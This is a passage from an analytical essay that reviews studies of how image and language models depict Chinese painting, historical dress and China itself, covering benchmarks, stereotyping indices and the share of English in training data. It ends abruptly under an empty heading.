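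Even a painter's style is more specific than "ink painting". *Beyond Starry Night* (2026), a study of how to steer image models towards a particular artist's style, sets out criteria for that of Qi Baishi (1864–1957), a painter famous for his shrimps, including restrained touches of colour on a paper ground, few strokes, changes of pressure, and a mixture of wet and dry ink. A generic misty landscape would meet few of them.

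### Stable Diffusion in 2023

Early tests mostly covered objects. *On the Cultural Gap in Text-to-Image Generation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested Stable Diffusion v1-4, an open model trained mainly on English captions. The paper's benchmark, C3, is now of historical interest.

To build the C3 test set, researchers asked GPT-4 what mistakes a model trained only on English data might make with Chinese culture, then had it write captions likely to cause them. People checked the first five captions, which GPT-4 used as patterns for thousands more. One describes a woman in a *qipao*, a close-fitting Chinese dress, holding a plate of hamburgers and fries. The researchers randomly selected 500 of the 9,889 captions for human evaluation. The published examples mostly describe scenes and don't ask for brush and ink, so C3 tests objects and settings much more than painting.

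Human raters gave 57% of the pictures generated from C3 captions a score of at least 3 out of 5, compared with 78% of those generated from a standard set of English captions. Culture can't explain the whole difference, because the C3 captions also name more objects, nearly 11 on average compared with fewer than four in the English set. But when a caption described a Chinese garden with an arched bridge and lotus flowers, Stable Diffusion left out both the bridge and the flowers.

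Liu and colleagues then trained the model further on 300,000 captioned pictures from the Chinese-language part of a web collection, after translating the captions into English by machine. They tried choosing the pictures at random, and also by a score that added three similarities: between the translated caption and the original one, the picture, and the objects that another program detected in the picture. Raters marked the results from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including these four:

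| Criterion | Original model | Random Chinese data | Data chosen by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects present | 3.66 | 4.27 | 4.74 |
| Cultural appropriateness | 3.61 | 4.22 | 4.71 |
| Visual aesthetics | 3.06 | 3.65 | 3.92 |
| Cohesion | 3.17 | 3.96 | 4.33 |

Even the random data helped, so the model's faults were fixable, but a lack of Chinese pictures may not have caused them. With random data, cohesion (how naturally the parts of a picture fit together) rose by 0.79 points, while cultural appropriateness rose by only 0.61. Perhaps any extra training would have improved this early model. Training it on 300,000 pictures from elsewhere would have tested this, but the paper reports no such experiment.

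### Four models and 320 Tang poems

Newer models do much better. *TangPoetryBench* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, August 2026) tested four models, each of which illustrated 320 poems from a standard anthology, *Three Hundred Tang Poems*. The models were Google's Nano Banana Pro, OpenAI's gpt-image-1, Midjourney V7 and Seedream 4.5, from the Chinese company ByteDance.

Every model received the same prompt, with the poem's title, author and full text but no explanation of its meaning. The model had to produce an elegant Chinese painting that reflected the poem's atmosphere, using as its main method one or two of six listed traditional techniques, such as ink wash, fine outlines and freehand brushwork. Clothing, buildings and objects had to match the poem's period. The picture could not contain any writing, which excluded part of the tradition, since painters often wrote poems on their paintings,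 as Wang Mian did on *Ink Plum*.

The 191 raters gave 1,527 ratings. A rater first guessed which of four poems a picture illustrated. After learning the answer, the rater scored the picture on ten dimensions, with a modern Chinese paraphrase of the poem for reference. Five experts helped design the rubric and gave 664 of the ratings. The paper describes the experts as native Chinese speakers with at least a master's degree, but doesn't say that any of them had studied painting.

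These are the average scores out of 100 on six of the dimensions:

| Dimension | Nano Banana Pro | gpt-image-1 | Seedream 4.5 | Midjourney V7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene (season, time, setting) | 94.6 | 94.4 | 93.9 | 77.9 |
| Cultural coherence | 95.6 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 80.7 |
| Artistic style | 96.0 | 92.0 | 91.1 | 68.5 |
| Core imagery | 86.7 | 84.2 | 86.2 | 63.6 |
| Emotional resonance | 79.8 | 82.1 | 80.9 | 59.7 |
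| Overall impression | 75.8 | 73.1 | 74.2 | 51.2 |

The complaint that image models can't draw Chinese objects, or that they put them in the wrong setting, is therefore out of date for three of the four. So is the complaint about garbled Chinese characters. These appeared in 71 of Midjourney's pictures and eight of Seedream's, but in none from Google's or OpenAI's model. Google's and OpenAI's models obeyed the ban on writing, so their pictures don't show whether they can write Chinese well. Seedream's more common fault was copying the poem into the picture, which it did 36 times.

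Neither the American nor the Chinese models did consistently better. Seedream, a Chinese model, was slightly behind Google's and OpenAI's models on scene, coherence and style, but the American model Midjourney came last on all ten dimensions. Seedream did best on the guessing task, where raters matched 87% of its pictures to the right poem, compared with about 80% for the next two models. Hu and colleagues attribute this to Seedream illustrating the poems literally, and suggest that a Chinese model may also suit the expectations of Chinese raters.

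Some of these models already have successors. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) announced a newer image model in November, and Cooper's *The image model race just split into four lanes* lists Seedream 5.0 Pro among the current leaders.

### One poem through the rubric

Meng Haoran's "Night-Mooring on the Jiande River" is four lines long. A traveller moors his boat by a misty islet at dusk and feels his sorrow afresh. The plain is so wide that the sky seems lower than the trees, and the river so clear that the moon seems close to him. Nano Banana Pro's picture of it received these scores, where 1 is the maximum:

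| Dimension | What the poem calls for | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Core imagery | A moored boat, an islet, a wide plain, the moon on the water | 1 |
| Scene | A river at nightfall | 1 |
| Cultural coherence | A boat and clothing that suit the Tang | 1 |
| Artistic style | A manner that suits classical taste | 1 |
| Emotional resonance | A lonely traveller's sorrow | 0.33 |

The picture also got full marks on the four technical dimensions: safety, image quality, freedom from AI errors such as extra fingers, and absence of stray text. A picture's quality score is the average of all ten dimensions. If the overall impression was "good", which counts as 0.75, this one's score was:

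(8 × 1 + 0.33 + 0.75) / 10 = 0.91

That equals the average score over all 320 poems for Nano Banana Pro, the best model in the test, so a picture can miss a poem's feeling and still score that well.

The mark of 0.33 means that the rater expected an emotion and didn't see it. In the picture, the traveller is small and turned away from the viewer. Hu and colleagues argue that conveying a poem's feeling requires a readable human face, and that image models tend to avoid drawing one. They count the lack of a readable face as the largest cause of failure on emotion, at 15% of the ratings where a poem called for one. But the option in their published rubric is only that the emotion was not visible, so a rater could choose it because the face was hidden or because the landscape was dull.

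Their explanation also fits Chinese landscape painting badly. Meng Haoran names the traveller's sorrow once, then writes about the sky, the trees, the river and the moon, without describing the traveller's face. Landscape painters often worked similarly, painting a tiny figure and leaving much of the picture to mist and blank paper. A large, sad face might have raised the score but taken the picture further from the tradition. The explanation is stronger for figure painting, where Chinese critics look closely at the eyes and expression.

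The models sometimes capture this kind of mood. Zhang Ji's "Maple Bridge Night Mooring" is also about a sorrowful traveller on a boat at night, and gpt-image-1's picture of it got full marks.

### What the high scores mean

Hu and colleagues call the drop in scores from scene and style to emotion the "depict-to-evoke gap". Part of the gap comes from the answer options. The top option for style was "suitable", which scored 1, while the top option for overall impression was "excellent", so a picture rated "good" scored only 0.75. Nano Banana Pro's 96 for style and 76 for overall impression could therefore come from raters who thought nearly every picture was suitable in style and good overall.

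Scene and emotion are easier to compare because the main options for both are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The three strong models scored 12 to 15 points lower on emotion than on scene, so some of the gap is probably real. Poems built on historical allusion or abstract feeling were the hardest to illustrate, while poem length made almost no difference.

The high marks for style also depend on raters who didn't always agree. Only 230 of the 1,280 pictures had more than one rater. For those, 91% of pairs of style ratings were within one level of each other, but this is weak evidence of agreement because the scale had only three levels. In the other 9%, one rater found the style suitable and the other found it clashing.

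Rating cultural coherence with a single question can also hide specific mistakes. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) used detailed lists of criteria, such as whether a drum's head was made of the right material. Five models, including OpenAI's GPT Image-1, rarely met every criterion for an object. The study didn't cover Chinese painting, but a similar list for a Tang boat or a scholar's robe might well lower scores of 95.

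The benchmark relied on people to judge the images. Standard automatic scores, which measure how well a picture matches its text, were nearly useless here. On one of them, VQAScore, all four models scored between 0.72 and 0.75, and the results did not distinguish Midjourney from Nano Banana Pro.

### A real painting as a guide

If words such as *qiyun* steer a model poorly, a user can show it a painting instead. *InkIdeator* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets designers do this. The tool contains 16,315 Chinese paintings, which GPT-4o mini labelled by symbol, emotion, composition and style. A designer selects labels and can add a painting as a visual guide. GPT-4o then turns the labels into a full description, and Midjourney makes the picture.

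Three raters trained in Chinese painting compared the tool's pictures for 20 sets of labels with pictures Midjourney made from only the labels and the words "Chinese painting". They rated the tool's pictures as more relevant to the labels (4.10 out of 5, against 3.73) and about equally faithful to the aesthetics of Chinese painting (3.40 against 3.42).

Wu and colleagues nevertheless found that adding a real painting as a guide could bring a picture closer to those aesthetics. This is plausible, but the evidence is only a few examples. Five of the 20 sets included a guide painting, and the paper doesn't give separate scores for them.

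The raters' comments are more useful than the averages. One rater noticed that the birds were missing from a picture made with a guide painting. Another found the colours of a different picture too heavy, more like a Western colour scheme, and a third picture had a face so prominent that the picture looked like an illustration. An experienced painter who tried the tool criticised a row of background houses for standing almost on one horizontal line. Chinese painters prefer an asymmetrical balance, which a model can fail to produce even if it draws every house correctly.

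Strong colour isn't Western in itself. Chinese "blue-and-green" landscapes, a tradition that goes back at least to the Tang, use bright mineral pigments. An 86-year-old landscape painter told the researchers that AI pictures were too vivid and that Chinese painters usually express subtlety, which is true of much ink painting. Strong colour is a fault when the user has asked for pale ink, or when the colours clash with the brushwork.

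Inaccurate labels may also have limited the tool. Specialists checked GPT-4o mini's labels for 44 paintings and found the composition label right for 12 and wrong for 25. The other seven were too unusual to judge easily. A designer who picks a composition label may pass one of these errors on to Midjourney.

### Scoring pictures by auction price

*HanMoVLM* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a vision-language model to grade human-made and machine-made Chinese paintings from 0 to 5. The model identifies the subject, examines parts of the picture, and then assesses brush and ink, *qiyun* and *yijing*, giving *yijing* the most weight. A picture that is attractive but closer to decoration than to painting gets a 0, while a 5 requires irreplaceable originality.

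The training grades for real paintings came from auction valuations. The top 10% by value got a 5, the next 50% a 4 and the rest a 3. Google's Gemini 3 Pro graded AI pictures from 0 to 3, and human experts reviewed those grades. An AI picture could therefore never be graded above a real painting. Yang and colleagues defend using prices because valuations are human judgements, but valuations also reflect fame, rarity and condition. A hasty sketch by Qi Baishi can cost more than a fine painting by an unknown artist.

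On 600 test pictures, HanMoVLM gave exactly the right grade 46.7% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash scored 37.0% with the same step-by-step instructions, and GPT-5.1 scored 18.4%. The comparison favours HanMoVLM, which was trained on thousands of examples of the grading scheme. The scheme counted a 4 for an excellent AI picture as wrong, so GPT-5.1 would have lost marks whenever it gave that grade, while HanMoVLM could have raised its score simply by learning to recognise AI pictures.

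The better evidence is a comparison with 43 researchers who had backgrounds in Chinese painting. They ranked AI pictures only, so the auction prices had no direct part in it. Yang and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

HanMoVLM scored 0.758, meaning it put about 88% of pairs in the same order as the researchers. GPT-5.1 scored 0.121, or about 56% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The published figures fit a test of just 22 sets of four pictures, and the paper doesn't report how closely the 43 researchers agreed with one another, but the difference between the models is large. Specialists seem to agree with HanMoVLM about which of several AI pictures is best, so a program that makes eight pictures could sensibly use it to choose one. The specialists' rankings don't support HanMoVLM's rule that the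 best AI picture is worth no more than the cheapest real painting.

HanMoVLM also ranked Google's Nano Banana first among the image generators, about two points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 and two Chinese models, Seedream 4.0 and Qwen-Image. An independent panel should confirm that lead, because another Google model had graded the AI pictures used to train HanMoVLM. Yang and colleagues also saw some Western influence, including a realistic dog in an otherwise Chinese-style picture.

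### Does *qiyun* need a human painter?

HanMoVLM treats *qiyun* as something visible in a picture. Many critics think *qiyun* also depends on who made the picture and how, in which case no AI picture can have it. *The transformation of traditional Chinese painting in the digital art wave* (2026), a review of 32 studies, ties *qiyun* to the artist's "cultivated intention" and argues that AI lacks both the idea that comes before the brush and the unbroken connection between heart and hand, which the classical theory requires. The Chinese University of Hong Kong Library trained a model that made convincing ink landscapes, but the library concluded that similar pictures don't imply similar intentions or an artist's feeling for nature.

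The eleventh-century critic Guo Ruoxu supported this view, holding that nobody can learn *qiyun* by practice and that a painter of high character will necessarily have it. But five centuries earlier, Xie He had paired *qiyun* with lively movement in his first canon of painting, and a viewer can look for lively movement without knowing anything about the painter.

The link between *qiyun* and character is doubtful even for human painters. Zhang Daqian, one of the most celebrated Chinese painters of the twentieth century, also forged old masters and fooled collectors. Either his forgeries had *qiyun* without an honest purpose, or experienced viewers couldn't tell that they lacked it. Zhang's decades of mastering the brush might explain any *qiyun* in the forgeries, but that would link it to training and manual skill rather than virtue.

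The argument that no hand made the strokes is stronger. A brushstroke records a movement, and a trained viewer can follow its speed, pressure and direction. A diffusion model removes noise from the whole picture at once, so the marks that look like strokes record no movement. A viewer who admires the speed of a line in such a picture is mistaken about how it was made. Yet a robot arm could make real strokes with a brush, and few critics would credit its work with *qiyun* for that alone, because they would also want somebody to have meant something by the strokes.

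Whether the claim that a machine can't achieve *qiyun* is true depends partly on how the word is defined. If *qiyun* includes a human maker's cultivation and intention, the claim is true however good the pictures become. If it means visible vitality, specialists could test the claim by judging new paintings and AI pictures without knowing which were which. The 2026 review doesn't distinguish these meanings. It recommends building "*qiyun*-sensitive evaluators", but a program that examines only the finished picture could detect only visible vitality.

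Problems caused by training data could be fixed with better data. The English word "crane" can mean a bird or a machine, for example, while the Chinese 鹤 means only the bird. *CTA-Flux* (2025) describes such ambiguities in Flux, an English-language image model, and reduces them by adding a component that handles Chinese meanings. But no amount of Chinese data would give a model a painter's life or hand. If *qiyun* requires those, Seedream lacks it as surely as gpt-image-1 does, so the lack can't be attributed to Western training.

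Some systems have a person do part of the work by hand. In Sun, Wang and Kuang's *Dream Brush*, an interactive installation, visitors write Chinese characters with a wet brush, and the system turns them into painting imagery based on each character's meaning, size and position. The visitor has an idea before moving the brush, but the strokes in the finished picture are not the visitor's. A critic who cares most about intention might find some *qiyun* in such a picture, while one who looks for *qiyun* in the brush line would not.

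## Stereotyped pictures of China and its people

A picture of a Chinese woman can be accurate in every detail and still help give a false idea of China. Suppose a user asks an image model for "women in China" and gets a woman in a pleated Ming dynasty skirt, standing in a walled garden among red lanterns. The skirt and the garden may be right for the period. But if the next ninety-nine pictures are much the same, a viewer who knows little about China will think that Chinese women live like this, although most wear modern clothes and live in cities.

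### Orientalism and error

Critics often call this pattern Orientalism, a term they take from the literary scholar Edward Said. In *Orientalism* (1978), he used it for the academic study of the East, for a style of thought that starts by dividing the world into East and West, and for the institutions through which Europeans described, taught about and ruled the East from the late eighteenth century onward.

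Said warned readers not to think of Orientalism as just "a structure of lies" that would collapse once someone told the truth. He examined an account's style, setting and historical circumstances, not its correctness. One of his main examples was Edward Lane's book on the customs of modern Egyptians, which he considered a classic of observation with brilliant details. He still considered it Orientalist, because Lane wrote as an outsider explaining Egypt to the West, and later writers used Lane's authority to describe other places.

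The term "Orientalism" needs some care when applied to AI pictures of China. Said wrote mainly about British, French and American accounts of Arabs and Islam, and deliberately left China out. He was also writing about power, including who gets to speak for whom, which researchers can't measure by counting stereotyped objects such as lanterns. They can measure whether a model keeps showing China as old and exotic while showing other countries differently, though this takes many pictures of several countries.

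### 396 pictures of twelve countries

In *Visual Orientalism in the AI Era*, Zhao and Liu (2025) compared pictures of 12 countries generated by three American models: OpenAI's GPT-Image-1, Midjourney and Google's Nano Banana. In September and October 2025, they gave each model prompts of the form "[concept] in [country]", such as "women in China". They used 11 concepts: the country itself, people, women, men, elderly, children, students, cities, architecture, festivals and cuisine. Each model generated one picture per combination, for a total of 396 pictures, 33 of them of China.

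Four vision-language models coded every picture on five dimensions:

- political symbols, such as flags and government buildings (a count)
- cultural symbols, such as traditional clothes, temples and lanterns (a count)
- prominence of the national flag, from 0 to 4
- any sign of state sovereignty, 0 or 1
- modernity, from 1 (fully traditional) to 5 (fully modern)

Zhao and Liu combined these into a Visual Orientalism Index. A positive score means that political symbols dominate, and a negative score means that the picture is "culturally exoticized":

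political index = 0.4 × flag/4 + 0.3 × sovereignty + 0.3 × political symbols/maximum

cultural index = 0.4 × cultural symbols/maximum + 0.3 × (1 − modernity/5) + 0.3 × (1 − flag/4)

Visual Orientalism Index = political index − cultural index

These are the averages per picture for seven of the countries:

| Country | Political symbols | Cultural symbols | Flag (0–4) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
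| United States | 1.79 | 1.92 | 2.13 | +0.170 |
| United Kingdom | 1.17 | 3.17 | 1.84 | +0.024 |
| Australia | 0.33 | 2.00 | 0.67 | −0.241 |
| France | 0.31 | 3.73 | 0.32 | −0.437 |
| Germany | 0.19 | 3.55 | 0.20 | −0.488 |
| China | 0.09 | 4.21 | 0.02 | −0.557 |
| Egypt | 0.09 | 4.67 | 0.00 | −0.637 |

Pictures of China had almost no flags but more than twice as many cultural symbols as pictures of the United States. They averaged only about half a symbol more than pictures of France, though, so the division isn't simply between East and West. Zhao and Liu conclude that Orientalism now separates the United States and Britain from everyone else. Australia doesn't fit this pattern well, and they suggest that its remoteness matters more than its language.

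A simpler explanation is that the index mostly detects flags. A flag raises a picture's score in four ways. It counts as a flag, as a political symbol and as a sign of sovereignty, and it also lowers the cultural index, which is subtracted from the political one. A picture of office workers in a glass tower, with no flag or traditional objects, scores 0 on the political index and 0.3 on the cultural one. Its total of −0.3 counts as exoticized, even though the picture is fully modern. Adding one large flag behind the workers raises the total above +0.5. A picture of American women surrounded by flags is also a stereotype, but it counts as the respectful case on this index.

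The count of cultural symbols is more relevant to China but has its own problems. The coding models counted each object separately, so a string of five lanterns counted as five symbols. The examples of cultural symbols in their instructions were a Chinese lantern, an Indian bindi, a Japanese kimono, Middle Eastern calligraphy and an African tribal pattern. None of these is Western, although the general list included churches. Two human experts checked 67 of the pictures and agreed well with the models (0.82, where 1 is perfect), but they used the same coding scheme.

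The paper also gives incompatible figures for modernity. In one passage, Western pictures average 4.12 out of 5 and non-Western ones 2.67. In a table that averages by country first, the scores are 0.53 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gap isn't statistically significant. Every country had 33 pictures, so averaging by country first shouldn't change the regional averages. Converted to the first scale, the non-Western score of 0.42 is about 2.7, which matches the earlier figure, but the Western score of 0.53 is only about 3.1, not 4.12. The claim that these models show the West as far more modern is therefore unreliable.

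### Did the prompts invite the stereotypes?

Some of them did. Anyone who asks for "festivals in China" can hardly complain about lanterns, and festivals produced the widest gap:

| Concept | Index, Western countries | Index, non-Western countries |
|---|---|---|
| Festivals | +0.064 | −0.647 |
| People | +0.030 | −0.447 |
| Students | +0.053 | −0.324 |
| Women | −0.189 | −0.523 |
| Elderly | −0.264 | −0.591 |
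| Cities | −0.459 | −0.473 |

The festival result also looks more certain than it is. The design produced 36 festival pictures, but the statistical test uses 144 observations. Zhao and Liu probably counted the four coding models' ratings of each picture as four separate pictures.

Most of the gap between Western and non-Western pictures of students may come from flags in the Western ones. The non-Western average of −0.324 is close to the −0.3 that a modern picture without flags would get, so the non-Western pictures may have been quite ordinary. The gap may therefore not be better evidence of bias, even though the word "students" doesn't imply tradition.

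The pictures of women are stronger evidence of stereotyping. Women in non-Western countries appeared with an average of 3.90 cultural symbols, compared with 2.52 for men in the same countries and 2.43 for Western women. No prompt asked for traditional dress, and flags don't affect this count. But the 3.90 average covers seven countries, including Brazil and Egypt, and only three of the pictures showed women in China.

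All the prompts also named the country. "In China" can reasonably mean "make this look Chinese", and a human illustrator might add a pagoda for the same reason. Somebody in Chengdu who wants a picture of students wouldn't normally add "in China". A better test would include prompts in which the place is incidental, such as "an accountant in Chengdu waiting for a late train", because their wording would not explain stereotyped details such as silk robes.

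### What East Asian users objected to

People from the region can notice faults that a count of symbols misses. Lan, An and colleagues (2025), in *Imagining the Far East*, recruited 36 East Asian users (20 Chinese, nine Korean and seven Japanese) to examine DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6 and Stable Diffusion 3. Each participant tried to produce "an attractive East Asian woman" with all three models, writing prompts in English, and then went through the pictures explaining any bias they saw. They made 675 pictures and found 43.7% of them satisfactory. The researchers sorted the complaints into 18 perceived biases in four patterns:

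| Pattern | Complaints | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Westernization | 144 | Heavy makeup, sharp cheekbones, a high nose, a broad smile |
| Sexualization and feminization | 64 | Revealing clothes, porcelain skin, women who are always young and slim |
| Overuse or misuse of cultural symbols | 63 | Ancient costume, mixed-up countries, unsuitable settings |
| Racial stereotype | 13 | Slanted eyes |

Some complaints about cultural symbols concern plain factual errors. A participant who asked for a Japanese woman got one in what looked like Chinese *hanfu*, and another who asked for a woman from northern China got southern scenery. Other pictures showed nothing impossible but were still stereotyped. One showed a Japanese mother in a kimono playing with her children in the park, which a participant found odd because mothers don't usually dress like that there. More careful prompting didn't always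 help. A Chinese participant asked Midjourney for modern clothes and still got ancient ones.

Westernization, the largest group, is the most doubtful evidence of misrepresentation. The task was to draw an *attractive* woman, so participants judged the pictures against their ideals of beauty, and a picture can show a real kind of Chinese face that matches no one's ideal. Some complained that a woman's skin was too dark or that she looked Thai, but many Chinese women have tanned skin, full lips or high cheekbones. The complaints also conflict. Participants considered large eyes Western and narrow ones a racial stereotype, although some acknowledged that certain East Asians do have narrow, upturned eyes. No single face could satisfy everyone, so the remedy is variety across many pictures.

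Lan and colleagues call their study exploratory. It is good evidence that people make these kinds of complaint, but it can't show how common the faults are, because the table counts complaints rather than faulty pictures and the researchers had asked participants to look for bias. The participants were all college-educated, with an average age of 23. The study didn't test a Chinese-made model or include pictures of Western women for comparison, who might also have come out young, slim and heavily made up. Newer versions have since replaced all three models.

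### Historical dress as a checkable case

People can settle whether a robe is Tang or Ming more easily than whether a face looks Western. *Hanfu-Bench* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,192 pictures of 496 *hanfu* outfits from online shops, television dramas and a university *hanfu* club. Nine people who knew the subject labelled features such as collar, sleeve and period. Three of them were assigned to each outfit, and a label counted only if all three agreed. Most of the clothes are modern reproductions, so the test covers enthusiasts' knowledge of historical styles more than archaeological finds.

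The researchers turned the labels into multiple-choice questions. Some were about one picture, and others asked the model to choose between pictures, for example by finding the outfit from after the Tang dynasty. Three people familiar with *hanfu* and three who weren't answered 160 questions of each type:

| | One picture (%) | Several pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People familiar with *hanfu* | 77.5 | 83.5 |
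| Doubao-1.5 (China) | 70.0 | 74.5 |
| GPT-4o (United States) | 66.3 | 66.7 |
| People unfamiliar with *hanfu* | 57.9 | 64.6 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 (China) | 52.5 | 27.5 |
| InternVL2.5 (China) | 50.6 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (China) | 48.3 | 48.1 |

GPT-4o did better on questions about Chinese historical dress than the people who hadn't studied it, but worse than those who had. On the full set of single-picture questions about period, the Chinese model Doubao scored 77%, GPT-4o 73%, and three other Chinese models no more than 45%. Those three are open models, and no comparable American model was tested, so the table can't be used to separate the effect of a model's size from that of its training data.

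Zhou and colleagues also tested whether AI could turn 50 traditional outfits into modern clothes. GPT-4o described each outfit and revised the description, and one of three image models then produced the new design. Five *hanfu* club members judged the results. A design succeeded if it scored at least 3 out of 5 for being recognisably clothing, for suiting modern daily life and for keeping *hanfu* elements. Stable Diffusion 2.1 succeeded most often, at 42%, and InstructPix2Pix least often, at 8%. SDXL kept the traditional elements well, largely because it changed the outfits so little.

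These image models were already old in 2025, so the 42% is not a guide to current ones. One failure is still instructive because it happened in the text, before any image was generated. The original outfit had plain, straight sleeves, but the revised description gave it wide, flowing cuffs. Many people associate flowing sleeves with ancient China, so a stereotype may have caused the factual error. A model could also answer every question in Hanfu-Bench correctly and still produce a stereotype, for example by showing the accountant in Chengdu in an accurately drawn Tang robe.

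*Hanfu* is popular in China today, and a young woman might wear it to a shopping centre, so even a robe isn't always a sign of the past.

### The same symbols in text

Language models also describe China largely through its past. In a 2024 comparison of Chinese and international models, the five symbols of Chinese culture that received the most attention were calligraphy, Confucian philosophy, the Forbidden City, Peking opera and the Great Wall. The answers contained little about contemporary development or technology, which the comparison describes as a general weakness of current models, including Chinese ones.

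The comparison did find differences between the two groups. For example, the international models gave a less complete picture of China's political ideas and institutions. That would be a serious gap in an account of modern China, but it matters less in an answer about cultural symbols. Most people asked for symbols of Italian culture would name the Colosseum long before the constitution. It would be a bigger problem if a user asked about life in Shenzhen and got an answer about calligraphy and Peking opera.

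Said warned formerly colonised peoples against applying Orientalist ideas to themselves, and a critic could see Chinese-made models as an example of this. A more ordinary explanation is that many Chinese people are proud of the Great Wall and write about it a lot.

### Image models in 2026

None of the closest 2026 studies repeats Zhao and Liu's test exactly, but *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) examines an important step that test left out. Many commercial systems use a language model to rewrite the user's prompt before generating a picture. When the researchers asked DALL-E 3 for "an opposition politician in Australia", the rewritten prompt added the Sydney Opera House and a koala.

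The researchers tested DALL-E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5, collecting the results for the two newer systems in March and April 2026. They submitted 280 prompts describing everyday situations, written in local languages with the place named. They measured flattening by averaging the share of added vocabulary that was distinctive to a place and the share of prompts that received at least one of that place's ten most distinctive words.

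China was stereotyped less than the Orientalism theory would predict. Rewriting stereotyped Switzerland and Finland the most, adding words such as "alpine", "chalet" and "snow" to nearly every prompt, whatever its subject. The words added for China were fairly distinctive but appeared mostly in prompts where they were relevant. In a separate experiment, two other image models produced more stereotyped pictures from the rewritten prompts than from the originals, which showed that rewriting can cause such pictures. That experiment covered the United States, Britain, Australia and India, with a smaller test on Switzerland, so the effect on pictures of China is still unmeasured.

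Urman and colleagues also found that DALL-E 3 refused 72% of the prompts about politics in mainland China, compared with under 17% for English-speaking countries. Company filters could therefore explain some of the missing political imagery. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because Zhao and Liu used newer models and didn't ask for political scenes, and Imagen 4 refused no prompts.

The language of a prompt can also introduce stereotypes. Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, prompted seven older image models in 14 languages, including Chinese, to depict people of 171 cultural identities. In at least two languages, six of the seven models tended strongly to depict the culture associated with the prompt's language rather than the one the prompt named. Prompts in languages with this effect often produced stereotyped pictures too.

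Chinese-made image models also fall back on stereotypes, though the evidence isn't specific to China. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen-Image with neutral prompts that left open an attribute people tend to stereotype. A Qwen model judged that 52.5% of the pictures showed the stereotype and 5.4% showed its opposite. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the figures were 37.0% and 3.5%. Explicitly asking for the opposite helped only partly. Where the model's default was strongest, it followed 97.3% of requests for the stereotype but only about 53% of requests for the opposite. This resembles Midjourney's response to the user who wanted modern clothes.

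## Does English training data explain the failures?

People who blame English training data for these failures usually rely on some or all of five premises:

1. Most of the text that models learn from is English.
2. English writing on Chinese thought is full of missionary, popular and New Age readings.
3. Models process Chinese partly through internal states that resemble English.
4. Preference training rewards answers that suit Western raters.
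5. Image models learn from English captions.

The first premise has the best evidence. But even if it is true, it doesn't by itself explain a particular failure, since a model could learn mostly from English and mistranslate the *Analects* for another reason, such as the difficulty of Classical Chinese.

### How much of the data is English

English made up 93% of the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, according to *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish such figures for their current chatbots. Reports on open models, which anyone can download, usually leave out the details too, so Takase and Honda estimated the mix of languages in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026). They had each model write 100,000 passages without a prompt, used a program to identify the languages, and assumed that the training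 data had a similar mix.

| Source | English (%) | Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web | 43.0 | 4.1 |
| Llama 2 (Meta's own figures) | 89.7 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 92.3 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 74.9 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 (Alibaba) | 77.7 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 73.4 | 22.8 |

The method gives only rough estimates. For Llama 2, they ranked the languages in much the same order as Meta's figures (a Kendall's tau of 0.77 to 0.80), but the percentages could still differ. The method was also less accurate for models that had been through later training, so it would be unreliable for ChatGPT or Claude. Still, the differences are large enough to support the first premise, even for the Chinese-made Qwen.

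The paper's figures imply that Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so even a 2.6% share would be roughly 400 billion tokens of Chinese. That is many times the combined length of the *Daodejing* and all its known commentaries, but the language shares don't show whether Meta included any of these texts.

### Popular English versions of the *Daodejing*

Chen (2024), in *Ursula K. Le Guin's Tao Te Ching*, describes three periods in which Western translators approached the *Daodejing* with different aims. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, translators compared the book with Christian doctrine. From about 1915 they used it to criticise Western values, and since the late 1970s scholars have tried to work more closely from Chinese sources.

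Popular versions also multiplied in the third period. Stephen Mitchell, who doesn't read Chinese, published one in 1988 that has sold over a million copies. The sinologist Paul Goldin complains that Mitchell skips key terms or replaces them with modern clichés. Another scholar, Russell Kirkland, calls Mitchell's and similar versions "Taoism of the Western imagination".

The American novelist Ursula Le Guin also knew no Chinese, but her 1997 version of the Daodejing isn't a careless New Age reading. She studied the book for more than 40 years, compared other translations, explained her choices in notes and had help from J. P. Seaton, a translator of classical Chinese. Goldin has doubts about the result but rates it the best of four versions by people who couldn't read the original. Le Guin wrote partly for women, because earlier translators' talk of kings and sages seemed to leave them out.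 That aim is modern, but chapter 6 of the Chinese text does refer to a "mysterious female" (玄牝). Le Guin's opening, "The way you can go isn't the real way", also keeps the image of a road, which Lau's "spoken of" loses.

A model trained on English text has probably learned from the translations by Legge, Lau, Mitchell and Le Guin, and from many web pages that quote them. No study seems to have measured the proportions or traced a chatbot's account of Dao to any of these translations. A researcher could ask chatbots about chapters where Mitchell departs from the Chinese and check whether the answers follow Mitchell. If the second premise explains the errors, the answers should follow Mitchell more often in English than in Chinese.

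Other modern languages also add meanings to old terms. *Graphilosophy* (2026), which describes a database of the Confucian Four Books for Vietnamese learners, notes that the Vietnamese word for *ren* has Buddhist connotations that the Confucian term lacked. DeepSeek's claim that true filial piety means living your own life well may have come from Chinese advice columns. Training on modern Chinese web pages instead of English ones could therefore replace one set of later interpretations with another.

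### English inside the model

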